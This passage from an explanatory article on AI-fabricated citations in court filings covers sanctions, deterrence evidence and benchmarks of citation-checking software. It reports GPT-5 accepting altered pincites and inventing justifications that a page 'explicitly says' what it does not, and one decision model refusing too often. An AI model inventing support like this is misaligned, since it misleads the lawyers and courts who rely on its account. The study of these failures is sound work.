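A lawyer who signs a brief without checking its cases already breaks Rule 11, and another rule would mostly add paperwork for lawyers who already check. But Rule 11 does not apply to motions about discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence, such as the two in *Johnson*. Manasco therefore had to rely on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which required her to find that the lawyers' conduct was equivalent to bad faith. In *Whiting*, the appeal rule on frivolous arguments allowed only fees and costs, so Bush needed the same power to impose the fines.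 A verification rule that applied to every filing could let judges penalise simple carelessness without relying on that power.

### Why a rising count does not settle the question

Manasco and Bush both concluded from the continuing cases that fines had failed. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported in April that, according to Charlotin, cases and penalties were increasing.

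A rising number of cases is weak evidence that sanctions don't deter lawyers when AI use is rising too. Suppose lawyers submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year and 1% contain an invented case, for a total of 1,000 bad filings. The next year they submit 300,000, and 0.5% contain one. The number of bad filings rises to 1,500 although the error rate has halved. Heavier penalties can themselves raise the number of reported cases, because an opponent who may recover legal fees has more reason to look for false citations and report them.

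The delay between a filing and a ruling also makes it harder to tell whether penalties deter lawyers. Feldman, Hersh, Irion and Egli had all filed their faulty briefs by about September 2025, before the heavier penalties of 2026, so their cases are not evidence that lawyers ignored those penalties.

Later cases show that *Johnson* did not stop every lawyer in Alabama from misusing AI. In *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), eight months after *Johnson*, a lawyer told a federal judge in the state how he had written a brief. He uploaded source material to ChatGPT for an outline, put the outline into a second AI tool, repeated this until he was satisfied, and pasted the result into a word processor. Law360's *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports that in May a federal judge in Birmingham, Alabama, barred a lawyer from the district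 for misusing AI and destroying the evidence. *Johnson* may still have deterred some lawyers, but no court would have written an opinion about them.

A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because AI tools have improved while penalties have grown.

Under the financial model of checking, larger fines might have only a modest effect. If a check again costs $600, a lawyer who thinks there is a 2% chance of a false citation would expect to lose only $150 on average from a $15,000 fine. The fine would have to reach $60,000 before checking was worth the money. Lawyers who trust their tool too much will therefore discount even a severe penalty, and convincing them that the tool makes mistakes might change their behaviour more than doubling the fine would.

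There is better evidence that sanctions proceedings change firms' procedures. After Judge Manasco ordered Butler Snow's lawyers to explain themselves, the firm reminded all its lawyers to verify citations, promised more training, and planned a review of every authority before filing. It did so before she ruled, and she never penalised the firm. But its 2023 policy had already required a full check, and Reeves ignored it.

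### A test that could answer it

An audit of randomly chosen filings could measure deterrence as well as the error rate. Researchers would compare the share of briefs with at least one invented case in courts that adopted a verification rule and in similar courts that did not, before and after the rule took effect. The effect of the rule would be:

(change in the courts with the rule) − (change in the courts without it)

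Suppose the share of briefs with fabricated citations falls from 1.0% to 0.8% in the courts with the rule and rises from 1.0% to 1.3% in the others. The better estimate of the rule's effect is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, because the share would probably have risen without the rule. A before-and-after comparison of only the courts with the rule would show a reduction of 0.2 points. With 10,000 briefs in each of the four groups, chance could move the 0.5-point estimate by about 0.4 points either way, so a smaller study might miss a real effect.

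Comparing courts that adopted rules with courts that did not assumes that fabricated citations would have followed the same trend in both groups without the rules. That may be false if courts adopt rules just after a run of bad cases, since the number of cases might have fallen anyway. Standing orders from individual judges allow a fairer comparison because many courts assign cases at random, so lawyers who appear before a judge with such an order should be similar to those who appear before a colleague without one. However, some lawyers will appear before both judges, and the order may lead them to check citations in all their filings, which would make it look less effective than it is.

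The effect of sanctions is harder to isolate because judges do not impose them at random. Researchers could still compare briefs filed in northern Alabama before and after *Johnson* with briefs from neighbouring districts over the same months. They would also need to check some quotations and holdings by hand, because lawyers who responded to a penalty by looking up only case names would cite fewer invented cases but misrepresent real ones just as often.

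## Software that checks citations

Software can now do part of the checking that courts demand of lawyers. The simplest programs look up each citation in a database and report whether a matching case exists. Others use a language model to read the decision and judge whether it supports the brief. A lookup can detect a nonexistent case or a case name that doesn't match the citation, but finding the other types of error requires reading the decision.

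### One citation, two kinds of check

Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, offers a free citation lookup that developers can build into their own products. According to its *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the tool finds the case citations in up to about 50 pages of text and compares them with 18.1 million citations in CourtListener. For each one, it reports a match, no match or several possible matches. It does not cover statutes, journal articles or short forms such as "id.", which refers back to an earlier citation.

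Liu and colleagues published a log of their own software checking a citation to the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. A brief quoted the phrases "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs" and cited "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". The software first looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" and found nothing, because the decision begins on page 599. When it tried page 599, CourtListener returned *Mohawk*. A program that only looks up citations would have stopped there and reported that the case was real, without checking either quotation.

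Liu and colleagues' software then opened the decision and marked both quotations as correct. It could not confirm the pincite because CourtListener's copy has no page numbers. A later web search found a document with "swallow" on page 605 and "institutional costs" on page 608. The brief's page range may therefore be slightly wrong, but the software did not decide whether it was.

### A test with planted errors

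Liu and colleagues built this software to see how well AI can check citations, using a set of 1,300 short texts that they named LePhantomCite. They took 1,000 of the texts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of those texts. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what a case decided, which the researchers had checked on Westlaw. Of the 4,499 citations in the whole set, 1,107 contain an error.

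The software is an agent, meaning that a language model chooses its next step. It lists every citation, quotation and legal claim in the text and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then picks one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching a decision or searching the web, and updates the list. It can take up to 30 steps.

With GPT-5 as its model, this agent found 84.4% of the errors in 390 of the texts, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Without the search tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with the Opus 4.8 model. It found fewer errors (62.8%) than GPT-5 with the search tools, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct.

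The next table gives recall, the share of errors found, for three models running the researchers' agent:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B, a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Name mismatch | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Misquotation | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Misrepresented authority | 83% | 60% | 46% |
| Wrong pincite | 53% | 19% | 19% |

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases may slightly overstate the software's ability. The researchers planted citations to reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas the citation for the invented *Varghese* decision in *Mata* gave a plausible location in a real reporter. The misquotations were harder to catch than many real ones, because the researchers replaced only a word or two with synonyms. GPT-5's 95% on those is impressive, and few people would do as well without comparing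 the texts word for word.

GPT-5 ran out of steps in 36.7% of its misses. Another 30.6% were reliability failures, such as stopping early or overlooking a passage. It also wasted steps repeating failed lookups, so a higher step limit or a better-designed agent would probably catch more. But the typical text had only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Running out of steps and stopping early could both be worse problems on a whole brief.

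Some apparent false alarms turned out to be mistakes by the people who wrote the briefs. One brief cited volume 216 of a reporter instead of 276, and another quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the original has "jurisdiction of all". These mistakes are minor, but they went uncorrected in federal appeals briefs, which are usually written more carefully than most. The researchers corrected their answer key to include these mistakes.

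### Precision when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. That is a much higher share than the 1% to 7% of fabricated citations that Liu and colleagues measured in drafts by the newer free ChatGPT models. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, falls when errors are rarer, because the checker sees more genuine citations that it can wrongly flag:

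precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the share of citations with an error, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of sound citations that the checker wrongly flags. The published results imply that *f* is roughly 40% for GPT-5 and 6% for Claude Code. These are approximate because the researchers scored passages, and one citation can have several. The table is an illustration that keeps *r* and *f* fixed and changes only *q*:

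| Citations with an error | Precision, GPT-5 | Precision, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the benchmark | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations and one error, GPT-5 would raise about 40 false alarms and Claude Code about six. A lawyer could look into six warnings in an afternoon, but 40 would take nearly as long as checking the whole brief, and a lawyer who found the first 20 to be false might well ignore the rest. Claude Code could therefore be the better choice for a mostly sound brief, despite its lower recall.

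Many false alarms come from gaps in the CourtListener database. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that CourtListener could not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66%, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better agents looked elsewhere before deciding. GPT-5, for example, confirmed *Walters v. Benedict College* by finding a federal court document that cited it.

### Models that have the right page and still miss the error

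Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pincites mainly to missing page numbers. About a fifth of the decisions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Verma (2026) avoided this problem in *Is this Citation on Point?* by giving models the text of the cited page and asking whether it supported the statement in the brief or opinion.

The models detected 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case, but when Verma changed only the page number, they detected 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Three legal analysts disagreed with Verma's labels on 12% to 16% of a small sample, so some of the altered pages may have supported the statement by chance. These disagreements are too few to explain the lower detection rates, so free access to page numbers would solve only part of the problem.

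In one example, a court opinion quoted the words "statements must be analyzed in context" from a decision about Donald Trump's casinos. Verma changed the cited page to one about competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, which it does not. GPT-5 invented a justification like this in about two-thirds of its misses. A lawyer who reads such a confident explanation has little reason to open the page.

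Many of the altered citations included a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught them. A good checker should therefore use text matching for quotations and reserve the language model for questions that need interpretation.

Verma also tried stricter instructions, telling the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it covered the right topic. On court opinions, recall rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the models also flagged more good citations, raising the false alarm rate by 1 to 25 points.

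Models do better when they have the full decision and only need to judge whether it supports a claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The best model was right 97% of the time, but it also seems to have written the claims, which may have helped it. Together, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address.

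Some of the hardest claims to check were plausible statements that the models could have drawn from sources other than the decision. One decision upheld a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law. Models often accepted a description of the crime as leaving the scene of an injury accident, though that description appears nowhere in the decision. Many lawyers would accept it too, and here they would be right about the law. But relying on outside knowledge is dangerous when the claim is about what a particular court held.

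### Asking a second model

A checker also needs to recognise when none of the available authorities fits. In Demir's October 2026 test, some items left out the right holding, and six text-generating models chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of these items. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the items that left out the right one.

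Jev was sometimes too cautious. It answered "none of these" in 26.2% of the items where the right holding was present, while every text-generating model did so in under 8%. Since a wrong holding is usually worse than a mistaken "none of these", a lawyer might still reasonably prefer Jev to models with higher overall accuracy.

Demir then tried accepting an answer only when two models of different types agreed, and sending the rest to a person:

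| | Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | Only when a decision model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong holding accepted | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless review by a person | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Right answer | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The second model added about 1% to the cost. If a wrong holding does *k* times as much harm as a needless review, the total harm is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair. The pair is better once *k* exceeds about 1.1, and a wrong holding in a court filing surely does more harm than that. Demir removed the right authority from 31% of items. It is probably missing less often in ordinary research, so the pair's advantage would be smaller there.

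The table also shows the limits of checking one model with another. The decision model repeated about half of Gemini's wrong answers, whereas two models making unrelated mistakes would rarely pick the same wrong holding. Demir and Canbaz found more variety among their seven models, and only eight of the 3,396 claims were too hard for all of them. Using different models helps, but Demir calls the method "a cheap check, not a substitute" for reading the case.

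### Paywalls and missing page numbers

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. About 10% of the distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected had no match in CourtListener. Most of these used a number assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, such as "2006 WL 644442". CourtListener may hold the same decision without that number, so Claude Code often searched for the decision's content instead. This can confirm that the case exists, but it doesn't check the number.

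Page numbers are a problem because they often come from commercial publishers, so a person without a subscription may be unable to confirm a pincite, with or without software. People can easily look up cases on Canada's CanLII, but Liu and colleagues note that it did not allow automated agents when they wrote. They want courts to provide free official versions of their decisions. This would help litigants without lawyers most, since large firms already pay for the databases.

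### What the commercial products check

Companies now sell many citation checkers, which differ in how much they check. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI compares citations with CourtListener. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* describes BriefCatch's RealityCheck as combining a database check with AI that looks for misquotations and misstated holdings. Clearbrief flags missing cases and gives a low "semantic score" when a source may not support the text, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025). Charlotin offers a checker called Pelaikan, which handles three documents a month for free and more under paid plans, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He therefore has a commercial interest in the problem he tracks, though he has played down its size.

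Black calls such tools a "necessary insurance policy" but gives no error rates for any of them. LawNext reports that Clearbrief cannot introduce hallucinations of its own because it uses "classic" rather than generative AI. That is an advantage over a model that invents justifications, but it doesn't show how many errors Clearbrief misses.

In LawNext's *LawDroid launches CiteCheck AI a fail safe against AI citation hallucinations* (2025), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi describes testing CiteCheck AI. The program flagged every invented case in the *Mata* filing in about 50 seconds. It also caught the fake citations that Ambrogi had added to an old brief. But it rejected some genuine ones, including a case whose name the brief had shortened to "U.S. Dep't of Justice", because it scored that name as 71.7% similar to the full one and required 80%.

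Ambrogi willingly accepted these false alarms for the sake of caution. The more worrying ones involved genuine cases with only a Westlaw number, which produced the same "not found" message as the invented cases. A lawyer who has seen the message on many real cases could easily explain it away, as Schwartz did with his failed search for *Varghese*.

Even so, cheap software gives more lawyers a financial reason to check whether the cases they cite exist. CiteCheck AI cost $25 a month for up to 100 reports in 2025. If uploading a brief and reading the report takes six minutes at $300 an hour, the check costs about $30 instead of $600. That is less than the $50 a lawyer would expect to lose by not checking, even if the lawyer sees only a 2% chance of a false citation.

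### Whether the human check gets lighter

Software relieves people of most of the work of checking for fabricated citations. A match with the right name, court and year is strong evidence that a case exists, so the lawyer needs to investigate only the citations without a match.

The saving is much less certain for misrepresented authorities. If a brief misrepresents two cases, a checker with GPT-5's 83% recall has a 31% chance of missing at least one, assuming the two results are independent. The brief may be worse than before if the lawyer would have read every case and now reads only the flagged ones, but it will be better if the lawyer would have read none. The software's value therefore depends on what the lawyer would have done without it, which none of these tests measured.

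Some lawyers may trust the checker too much. The law students in the Los Angeles trial sometimes over-relied on their assistant, even though the evidence was one click away. By Feldman's account, three rounds of AI review failed to catch the invented cases in *Flycatcher*. A checker that displays the relevant passage is safer than one that gives only its conclusion, because the lawyer can read the evidence instead of relying on the software's description of it.

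Checking citations one by one also cannot reveal omitted cases or AI-written arguments that "quietly hurt the client", as Hicks (2026) puts it in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

At least one federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, has decided that checking citations with software is not enough. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court adopted a rule requiring a person to review every filing that uses AI. Lawyers there can still use a checker to decide which cases to read first.

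Opponents and courts may gain more from these tools than the lawyers who file the briefs. Most opponents and courts do not look up every citation now, so an automated check would add protection without replacing a more careful check. Judges are also starting to expect opponents to check citations. Black reports that in *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appeal judge criticised the opposing lawyer for not alerting the court to false citations. Verma notes that in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court refused to award sanctions payable to the opposing lawyers, who had not reported the fabrications.

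Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents when people file them, or beforehand. Screening would catch many invented cases before an opponent or judge spent time on them. But a court that automatically rejected every unmatched citation would turn away honest filers because CourtListener has gaps, so a clerk would still need to look at each warning.
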